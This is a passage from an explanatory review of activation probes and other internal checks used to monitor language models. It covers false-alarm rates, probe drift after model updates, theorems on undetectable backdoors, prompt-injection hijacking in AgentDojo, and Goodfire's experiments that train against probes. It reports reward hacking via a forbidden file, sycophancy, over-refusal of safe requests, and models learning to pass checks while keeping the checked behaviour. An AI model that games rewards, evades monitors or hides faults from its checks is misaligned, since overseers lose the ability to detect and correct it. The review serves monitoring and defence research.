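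These benchmarks are also an easy test for a monitor because reward hacking is so common in them. If half of 1,000 runs involve reward hacking, a monitor that catches 95% of them at a 1% false-alarm rate raises 475 true alarms and five false ones. In the opening example, where the fault was rare, the same error rates made more than 99% of the alarms false. Whether the probes would be useful where hacking is rare depends on how often they flag runs without hacking.

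### The same probe under different settings

A serving system groups requests into batches, and the batch size affects how the hardware rounds numbers. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured how often these rounding differences change a probe's classification. Khatri trained 768 probes on the activations of three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, then varied the batch size and the number format.

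Between two runs, only 0.076% of verdicts changed for probes that read the last token of the prompt, compared with 2.8% for probes that read the 20th generated token. Almost all of the changes in the second group occurred because the two runs had generated different text. When the runs had produced the same tokens at the positions Khatri checked, 0.15% of verdicts changed, compared with 12.9% when the tokens differed. In bf16, changing the batch size alone led to different tokens by the 20th position in a quarter of cases.

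Average accuracy hides most of these changes. If 14 verdicts in 1,000 go from right to wrong and 13 go from wrong to right, 27 verdicts change but accuracy falls by only 0.1 percentage points. Khatri therefore recommends reporting how often individual verdicts agree. A service can also run the finished text through the model again under fixed settings and apply the probe to those activations.

Other checks may be less stable than probes. In bf16, changing the batch size replaced some of an activation's ten nearest neighbours even at the prompt, and by the 20th generated token the sets from the two batch sizes overlapped by only 45%. This would affect the nearest-neighbour scores described earlier. Gemma-3-4B failed completely in fp16, another 16-bit format, because its activations exceeded the largest number the format can store. A check would have had no valid activations to use.

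The probes' tasks were easy (sorting film reviews by sentiment and detecting spam), and the batches were small for a commercial service. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive, because they work at low false-alarm rates and on cases closer to the threshold.

### From a score to an alarm

An AI agent may take many steps or make several attempts at one task, and the check can raise a false alarm on each one. If the false-alarm rate is 5% per attempt and false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 20 attempts, it is about 64%. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, argues that developers should therefore set false-alarm limits for whole tasks, since a false alarm interrupts the task and someone may have to review it.

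Gao used the AgentDojo benchmark to test a probe that predicts whether an agent will follow instructions hidden in a tool's output to hijack it. The agent attempted each case ten times. Across individual attempts, the probe had an AUROC of 0.922. But with a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of cases, it flagged none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the hidden instructions at least once.

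A check can have an AUROC of 0.92 and still catch no faulty cases at a 5% false-positive rate. Suppose every faulty case scores higher than 92 of 100 sound cases but lower than the other eight. The AUROC is 0.92, but a threshold that flags only the five highest-scoring sound cases is higher than every faulty case's score.

For two other probes, thresholds meant to give a 10% false-alarm rate gave 18.7% and 20.0% on the test cases. Gao treats the AgentDojo results as insufficiently supported because they did not meet the minimum of 40 faulty cases set in advance. The test also allowed ten attempts per case as a deliberate stress test, and a system that tries each task once would have fewer false alarms. In a test on high-stakes requests, a monitor that combined activations with the visible text did better, catching 64% of the relevant cases at the 5% setting.

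A checker also needs many sound cases to set a threshold with confidence. It might use the highest score among $m$ independent sound cases as the threshold. This threshold is too low if more than 5% of all sound cases score above it, which requires all $m$ cases to come from the lower-scoring 95%. The chance of that is at most $0.95^m$, which first falls below 5% at $m$ = 59.

Certifying the 0.01% false-alarm rate from the opening example would require about 30,000 independent sound cases by the same calculation, and repeated attempts at one task don't count as independent. Another of Gao's tests had only 23 such cases, too few to certify even a 10% limit, so the procedure set no threshold, although the probe's AUROC was 0.874.

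### Training on a handful of faults

Rare faults are also hard to learn from. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam messages and dishonest answers, using one to ten positive examples of each. They compared training sets that had equally few negative examples with sets that had 1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty.

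The additional negative examples raised the average AUROC of the five best types of probe by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for honesty. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the probes caught 9.3 percentage points more spam and 3.4 points more dishonest answers. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the AUROC hardly improved. This is convenient for monitoring, because a service has plenty of normal activations and few known faults.

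Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write more spam. Doubling the number of positive examples this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but increasing it ten- or twentyfold made the probes worse. Some of the synthetic messages were very similar to one another, so the probes may have learned the language model's style.

The title overstates what the experiments show. Spam is an easy concept for a language model, and the few examples came from the same collection as the test messages. On text messages from another collection, the additional negative examples slightly reduced the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate. The first few known cases of a new kind of misbehaviour may also resemble one another more than they resemble later cases.

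### When the model changes

Developers regularly finetune or compress their models, and a probe trained on the old activations may not work on the new ones. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, and a probe raises an alarm when the first is above 4. Before an update, a harmful request produces the activation (5, 0), which triggers the alarm. If the update rotates this activation to (3, 4), the alarm no longer goes off, even though the model still represents the request as harmful.

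Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes for four properties, such as harmful requests and personal information, on two models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, then kept the probes fixed while the models changed. Quantization lowered the AUROC by at least 0.05 in only 1.9% of 840 cases. As we saw earlier, a comparison with a reference run can detect 4-bit weights within a few tokens, but these probes tolerate such changes, presumably because quantization hardly moves activations along the direction a probe measures.

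Finetuning did much more damage, lowering AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases, and in 54% when the finetuned model was also quantized. In 13.75% of cases, AUROC fell below 0.70, which Duan considers unusable. Over all updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for probes for personal information, but in only 8% for probes that tell unsafe requests from safe ones with similar wording.

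The AUROC also understates the practical loss. For probes that detect harmful requests, the median AUROC fell by 0.024, but the share of harmful requests caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by ten percentage points.

New probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so most of the information was still present but represented differently. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. The developer runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the original probe to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, although Duan counted a case as repaired if the probe regained half its lost performance or reached an AUROC of 0.70. For personal information and harmful requests, the method restored nearly all of the lost performance on average.

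### Moving a probe between models

Duan's repair works on two versions of one model. Two unrelated models may have activations of different lengths, and even when the lengths match, the coordinates have different meanings. Relative representations avoid this problem by describing an activation through its similarity to a fixed set of examples, called anchors. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, use the angle between activations:

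$$r(x) = \big(\theta(h(x), h(a_1)),\ \dots,\ \theta(h(x), h(a_k))\big)$$

Here $a_1$ to $a_k$ are the anchors, $h$ gives the activation for an input, and $\theta$ is the angle between two activations. Suppose two anchors have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) in one model, and a new input has (0.6, 0.8). The angles between the input and the two anchors are 53° and 37°. In a second model, the anchors might have activations (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the input (−0.8, 0.6). All the coordinates differ, but the angles are the same, so a probe that takes these angles as input gives the same output for both models.

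The second model in this example is a rotated copy of the first, and rotation preserves angles. Independently trained models aren't exact rotations of each other, so researchers have to test whether their angles agree well enough. Bakker and Louizos used 300 or 600 anchors and joined the activations from all layers into one long list before computing the angles, so they didn't have to match up layers. To move a probe to a new model, they only had to run the anchors through that model, without labels.

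The researchers trained probes on several models, used labelled data from those models to choose the probe that transferred best, and applied it to a held-out model. The table shows the resulting AUROCs, along with those for GPT-OSS-20B, which comes from a different family. The trivia probes predict the correct answer to a multiple-choice question, the two safety probes detect unsafe responses, and the mathematics probe predicts whether a solution will be correct.

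| Task | Trained on the same model | Moved to a held-out model | Moved to GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.937 | 0.896 | 0.944 |
| Safety, BeaverTails prompts | 0.949 | 0.864 | 0.575 |
| Safety, Toxic-chat prompts | 0.875 | 0.836 | 0.669 |
| Mathematics | 0.818 | 0.780 | 0.524 |

Bakker and Louizos report that their probes keep at least 85% of their AUROC above chance on average when transferred to held-out models. For mathematics, for example, it falls from 0.318 to 0.280, so the probes keep 88% of it. The losses were larger when they measured the share of cases caught at a 10% false-alarm rate. Their probes also held up better than ordinary ones when they finetuned two Qwen models.

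Transferring a probe to a new model can fail even when that model has the necessary information. On GPT-OSS-20B, the transferred mathematics probe performed close to chance, but a probe trained directly on that model reached an AUROC of about 0.785. On Llama-3.2-3B, all the transferred probes performed at about chance on one set of trivia questions, although a probe trained on that model did well.

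A developer therefore needs labelled examples from the new model to check whether a probe still works, and these are hard to get for rare faults. The BeaverTails result for GPT-OSS-20B has a standard error of 0.126, because the newer models gave unsafe responses to only 1.0–4.8% of the prompts, or about two to ten in a test set of 200.

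## What can a check not establish when the model produces the activations it reads?

Even a probe that kept working after every model update would measure only a small part of each activation. Suppose an activation has three numbers and a probe's weights are (1, 2, 2). The activations (4, 1, 1), (0, 2, 2) and (8, 0, 0) all score 8, so the probe can't tell them apart. They lie on a plane where every activation scores 8. If an activation has 4,096 numbers, a linear probe measures one weighted sum of them, and the activation can still change in 4,095 independent directions without affecting the score. With a hundred linear probes, at least 3,996 such directions remain.

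The same is true of any check that compresses an activation, even if it uses all the numbers. The Mahalanobis distance depends on every coordinate but yields a single number, and a 4,095-dimensional surface of activations lies at the same distance from the mean. An activation of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each takes 65,536 bits, while a score might take 32, so each score would correspond to an average of 2^65,504 different activations.

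A check can be strong even if many different activations would get the same score. Countless files share each SHA-256 digest, but nobody can feasibly find two of them. Most activations that share a probe's score also never occur in practice, because normal activations occupy small parts of the space. If a high score nearly always accompanies French text in a given model, it is good evidence of French. But this inference assumes that the numbers the probe doesn't read keep their usual relation to the score. The model produces both, so anyone who doubts the model has reason to doubt that relation too.

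Reading all 4,096 numbers would determine the state completely, but the checker would also need expected values to compare them with. A reference run of the specified model provides these, but a match establishes only that the activations are authentic, because the reference run also reproduces any backdoor in that model.

### Backdoors that no efficient check can find

Inspecting the whole model doesn't always help either. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved two limits on what efficient checkers can detect, under standard cryptographic assumptions. A checker is efficient if its running time grows at most as a fixed power of the size of the problem.

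If secure digital signatures exist, a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor in any model from a checker who can send it inputs but can't see its weights. No efficient checker of this kind can find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. For specific algorithms that learn on top of randomly generated features, the trainer can hide a backdoor even from a checker who also sees the weights and the training data. The trainer follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers, yet no efficient checker can distinguish the result from a clean model.

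The second proof doesn't cover transformers trained in the usual way. In both cases, the checker has to find the fault without being given a suspicious input. A check that runs while the model processes an input has an easier task, because that input may contain the trigger.

### A game between an attacker and a defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this easier task as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The functions in the game output 0 or 1 for each input.

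1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function *f* from a given class.
2. A random draw from this distribution determines the trigger, *x\**.
3. The attacker chooses a second function *f\** from the same class. It must disagree with *f* on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either *f* and a fresh random input, or *f\** and the trigger, and has to decide which.

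The defender sees a complete description of the function and can draw random inputs with the function's outputs. The attacker knows the defender's strategy. A class of functions is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some defender strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, where guessing would win half the time.

The trigger has to be random because otherwise the attacker could make the two cases look identical. Suppose every function in the class outputs 1 on one special input and 0 on all others. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could make it the special input of the original function and choose a random special input for the altered one. In both cases, the defender would see a function with a random special input and an unrelated random input. The defender could do no better than guess, even though this class of functions is very simple.

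### When defence is possible

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the result depends almost entirely on the class's VC dimension, which measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible pattern of answers. Consider functions that output 1 for every number above some threshold. One number can get either answer, but with two numbers no threshold gives 1 to the smaller and 0 to the larger, so the VC dimension is 1. For a class with VC dimension *d*, the best possible confidence is

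$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". If *d* is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one answer in a million, *d*ε is 0.001, so the defender fails very rarely. If it changes one answer in a thousand, *d*ε is 1 and the formula may guarantee nothing better than a guess.

The winning strategy is to relearn the function from small samples. The defender draws random inputs, labels them with the received function's answers, learns from these examples to predict the answer to the suspicious input, and repeats this many times. If most predictions disagree with the function's actual answer, the defender reports a backdoor. With ε = 1/10,000 and 2,000 examples per sample, at least four samples in five contain no input on which the two functions differ, so the predictions mostly follow the original function.

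The general version of this strategy takes exponential time. But if an efficient algorithm can learn every function in the class from examples, the defender can use it to make the strategy efficient, so learnable classes are defendable. Christiano and colleagues also show that some defendable classes are not learnable, at least in an idealised setting with random functions.

Decision trees are one example of a model with a fast defence. A decision tree tests single bits of the input until it reaches an end point, called a leaf. A leaf at depth *k*, meaning one reached after *k* tests, receives a fraction 2^−k of uniformly random inputs. Suppose the trigger reaches a leaf at depth *k* in the original tree and one at depth *m* in the altered tree. The two trees disagree on every input that reaches both leaves, which is at least 2^−(k+m) of all inputs. If ε is 2^−60, *k* + *m* must be at least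 60, so one of the two leaves is at depth 30 or more. In an original tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting that deep. The defender can therefore reject every input that takes 30 or more tests.

This test needs no trusted examples and looks only at how the function processes the given input. Christiano and colleagues call such defences mechanistic. A similar check on a logical formula would look for gates that receive unusual combinations of inputs. An example found by Thomas Read shows how this can fail. A formula with 21 inputs outputs 1 when the last two are both 1. An altered version also outputs 1 when the first 20 are all 1. Written in the obvious way, the altered formula has a part that switches on for about one random input in a million, which a check could notice. An equivalent formula has no such rare event, because each of its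 gates receives every combination of its own inputs at least an eighth of the time.

### When efficient defence fails

The main negative result concerns logic circuits whose size grows at most as a fixed power of the input length, a class that includes neural networks that compute with rounded numbers. Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing for this class as a whole, even if the attacker changes the answer to a single input. A defender with unlimited time, though, would win almost every game.

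The proof assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, exist. It also assumes that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, meaning that an efficient program can rewrite circuits so that nobody can feasibly tell which of two circuits with the same behaviour it started from. Cryptographers have constructed indistinguishability obfuscation from well-studied assumptions.

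These theorems are about the worst case, where one well-hidden backdoor is enough to make a whole class of functions indefensible. They don't show how often ordinary training produces a function with such a backdoor. Christiano and colleagues think training is unlikely to arrive at their construction, but find it much more plausible that a trained network is obfuscated in an informal sense. A real defender may also have the training data and a record of the training, which the defender in the game lacks. In Christiano and colleagues' construction, a defender who knew one secret that the attacker used to build the function could easily detect the trigger.

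The positive theorems don't transfer directly either. Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves cooperatively only while it detects signs that it is in training. In that case, the trigger results from the architecture and the training data rather than from a random draw. Relearning the function is also an unsatisfying defence when a similar learning process produced the fault.

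*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a more direct reason why the worst case may not arise in training. Suppose an attacker labels 5,000 inputs as triggers or non-triggers according to a secret rule, and the model learns the rule from these labels alone. A defender with as many labelled examples can then learn the rule by running the same training procedure. If the rule is too hard to learn this way, the attacker's training fails too. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker's success and the defender's success at reconstructing the rule rose together for an easy rule, and both stayed at chance for a rule based on a hard cryptographic problem.

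The defender still needs labelled triggers, which an attacker can make very rare. Kaneko's result also doesn't apply if the attacker writes to the weights directly or controls the randomness of training, as in the proof by Goldwasser and colleagues.

### When training rewards a pass

A developer who has a check for a fault will be tempted to train the model until it passes, which can destroy the check's value as evidence. Suppose half of all candidate models are faulty, and the check passes 95% of sound models and 10% of faulty ones. A model that passes then has about a 90% chance of being sound (0.475/(0.475 + 0.05)). If training raises the pass rate of faulty models to 95% without repairing any, that chance falls to 50%, and a pass provides no information. Training may instead have repaired the faults, but the check can't distinguish the two outcomes because its score improves either way.

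*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) notes experiments showing that models can learn to pass such checks while keeping the behaviour being checked for. Training can produce this result without any intention to deceive, because it adjusts the weights in whatever way lowers the penalty.

Researchers disagree about whether to use internal checks in training. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a post on LessWrong, raises the objection that optimization pressure on such a technique eventually degrades it. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* replies that training usually finds the solution that is easiest to learn, so a check only needs to be harder to break than the desired behaviour is to learn. A comment on the same post points out that many reward models are already linear probes on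 the final residual stream, so developers have long trained against something similar.

### Probe signals in training

Fel and colleagues at Goodfire tested this use of probes in November 2026. Their main experiment on reward hacking used Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model. The model had to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equaled a target. The prompt gave only a range for the target, and the exact value was in a file that the model was told not to open. The target was always the lowest number in the range, so the model could also use that pattern as a permitted shortcut.

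The model made 32 attempts at a time, and training made the attempts with the highest rewards more likely. For each attempt, the researchers measured how far the activations at layer 19 lay along a direction for reward hacking, and took the highest value over all tokens. They expressed this value in standard deviations from the group's average and subtracted 0.4 times the result from the reward. An attempt with a reward of 1.0 and a probe score one standard deviation above average would therefore get 0.6. (The penalty was weaker when the rewards in a group hardly differed.)

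Ordinary training raised the share of attempts that opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. A penalty based on a random direction didn't prevent this. With the probe penalty, the model almost stopped opening the file, and by the end of training it solved 96–98% of the problems without the file. The record of the model's actions, a measure separate from the probe, confirmed this gain. The effect carried over to 512 chess puzzles with a forbidden solution file. Models trained with the penalty opened that file in at most 0.4% of cases, compared with 99% after ordinary training and 30% before any training.

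The probe's value as a monitor depended on how training used its score. If the score is only part of the reward, training makes high-scoring attempts less likely. If training also uses the gradient of the score, it can change the weights so that the same text gets a lower score. Fel and colleagues tested this by running the same held-out texts through the trained models. When the gradient passed through the probe, the probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57, even though the model had stopped opening the file. In the other variants it was still 0.87–0.90. A new linear probe reached 0.97–0.98 in every case.

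Another experiment used a harmfulness score as the entire reward. The table shows results for Mistral-7B. The first column is an automated grader's score for answers to harmful requests (lower is better). The other two columns give the share of safe requests the model answered. The second column covers requests the researchers used to choose which version of the model to report, and the third covers other safe requests.

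| Training | Harmfulness | Safe requests answered | Safe requests answered, unseen | Original probe, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 98% | 91% | 0.87 |
| Gradient through the probe | 0.16 | 98% | 91% | 0.64 |
| Reward from the model's own activations | 0.01 | 80% | 72% | 0.84 |
| Reward from a frozen copy's activations | 0.01 | 80% | 67% | 0.84 |

Fel and colleagues describe the side effect as "a few more refusals", but the version with the frozen copy refused a third of the unseen safe requests. They also ran each setting only once. The probe's accuracy did fall when the gradient passed through it, whether or not they retrained the probe during training. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* expresses more concern about methods that regularly retrain the probe, but in Fel and colleagues' runs, passing the gradient through the probe mattered more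 than retraining it.

A third experiment tried to prevent sycophancy, here meaning abandoning an answer when the user objects. Training on pairs of better and worse answers had made OLMo 3 more sycophantic, although a language model judged fewer than 1% of the examples to be sycophantic. Removing 30,000 pairs that the researchers' probe flagged helped only slightly, so they penalised the model when its preference between two answers depended on where its activations lay along a sycophancy direction. Sycophancy then stayed close to its level before training on the pairs, and the average score on six benchmarks was close to that from training without the penalty.

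The researchers measured sycophancy by objecting to the model's answers and counting how often it changed them, so this gain was also measured without the probe. The original direction's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, and a newly trained probe separated the cases perfectly. The method worked on models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. The models trained in the reward-hacking and harmfulness experiments had at most 9 billion, so these results provide little evidence about the largest current systems.

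In an earlier experiment, Goodfire used probes as rewards to train Gemma-3-12B-IT to invent fewer claims. Goodfire reported a 58% reduction, but a probe was also running while the model answered, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of training.

### Keeping a check out of training

A developer can keep a second check out of training, but its result remains independent evidence only if training against the first check doesn't also change what the second one reads. In the harmfulness experiment, the gradient passed through a probe at layer 19, but probes at other layers, from about layer 6 onwards, also lost accuracy. A probe at a different layer of the same network is therefore not independent enough.

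This approach also assumes that nobody uses the second check to choose between models. Suppose the check passes 10% of faulty models, and a developer trains ten faulty versions and releases one that passes. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, even though training never used the check. Keeping part of the check secret, as SVIP does, helps only as long as that part stays secret.

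Training a new probe afterwards avoids some of these problems but requires labels that don't come from the old probe. The record of opened files supplies such labels for reward hacking, but they are much harder to get for a belief that a model conceals.

A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is gone. In one experiment with an image model, a procedure meant to erase information about the background from one layer left the original probe with an AUROC of 0.44 and a new linear probe with 0.59. A nonlinear probe still scored above 0.98, and the linear probes' scores recovered within two layers. If the original probe and a new linear probe both fail, Fel and colleagues suggest trying a nonlinear probe, then another layer, and finally a different model that reads the text.

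### A frozen reference

A frozen copy of a trusted model can score the text that the trained model writes. Training can't alter the copy's activations, but this works only if the copy is sound and the text contains evidence of the fault. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that reading the text with another model doesn't establish what the trained model represents internally.

Training can still change the model's answers to suit the frozen copy. When Fel and colleagues trained for longer, the answers became long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which received low harmfulness scores. Anyone who uses a frozen copy therefore needs to measure separately whether the answers are still useful.

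### Weights and unlike checks

The weights provide evidence that activations don't, but comparing a finetuned model with its base version assumes that the base version was clean. Lyons Keenan and colleagues propose functional attribution, which perturbs the weights, to complement activation checks, but it still needs a trusted set. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for some training algorithms, even complete access to the weights isn't enough to detect a backdoor.

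Agreement between several checks is convincing only if they fail for different reasons. If three checks each miss 10% of faults independently, all three miss the same fault in only 0.1% of cases. If all three react to the same feature of the input, they miss the same 10%, so the second and third add nothing. The Alice and Bob experiments showed that such overlap is common, since different activation-based detectors mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks.

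A check that reads activations may detect nothing that reading the output would miss. *Linear Probes Add Little for Verifiable Reward Hacking* describes a probe that scored nearly perfectly on held-out data. It added almost nothing, because the hack was a value copied directly from the prompt, which anyone could spot in the answer.

A checker can measure how often two checks miss the same known faults. Applying this rate to unknown faults assumes that they resemble the known ones, but an attacker who knows both checks can look for a fault that passes both.

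### Checking the checker

Many of these checks are trained networks. The axial lie detector is a small transformer, activation oracles are language models, and both parts of a natural language autoencoder start as copies of the model they describe. A learned checker can have its own shortcuts, blind spots or backdoor, and so can any network used to look for them. Having the model report on itself doesn't solve this problem, because the report comes from the network being checked.

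Simple checkers are easier to inspect but detect less of the information in an activation. A linear probe that reads 4,096 activation values has 4,097 parameters, one weight for each value plus a bias, and anyone can repeat its arithmetic. But inspecting the parameters doesn't reveal whether the probe was trained on correct labels. A checker that is itself a trained model also needs checking, and this chain ends only when a check rests on something people can confirm without trusting another trained model, such as a record that a file was opened or a calculation they can repeat.

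A chest X-ray experiment by Fel and colleagues shows how many learned parts a single result can depend on. A classifier for collapsed lungs had learned to detect the chest drains that doctors use to treat them. A sparse autoencoder split the activations of an image model into features, and the language model Claude Opus 5.5 picked out those that seemed unrelated to the disease. Training then discouraged the classifier from relying on them. In several versions of the experiment, its accuracy on the hardest group of patients rose from 33.3% to at least 56.0%, the level of a classifier trained on balanced data.

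The researchers used drain labels to choose the settings and measure the result, although nobody had to tell the system about drains. Those labels came from an automatic detector, and each group in the test set contained only 25 patients.
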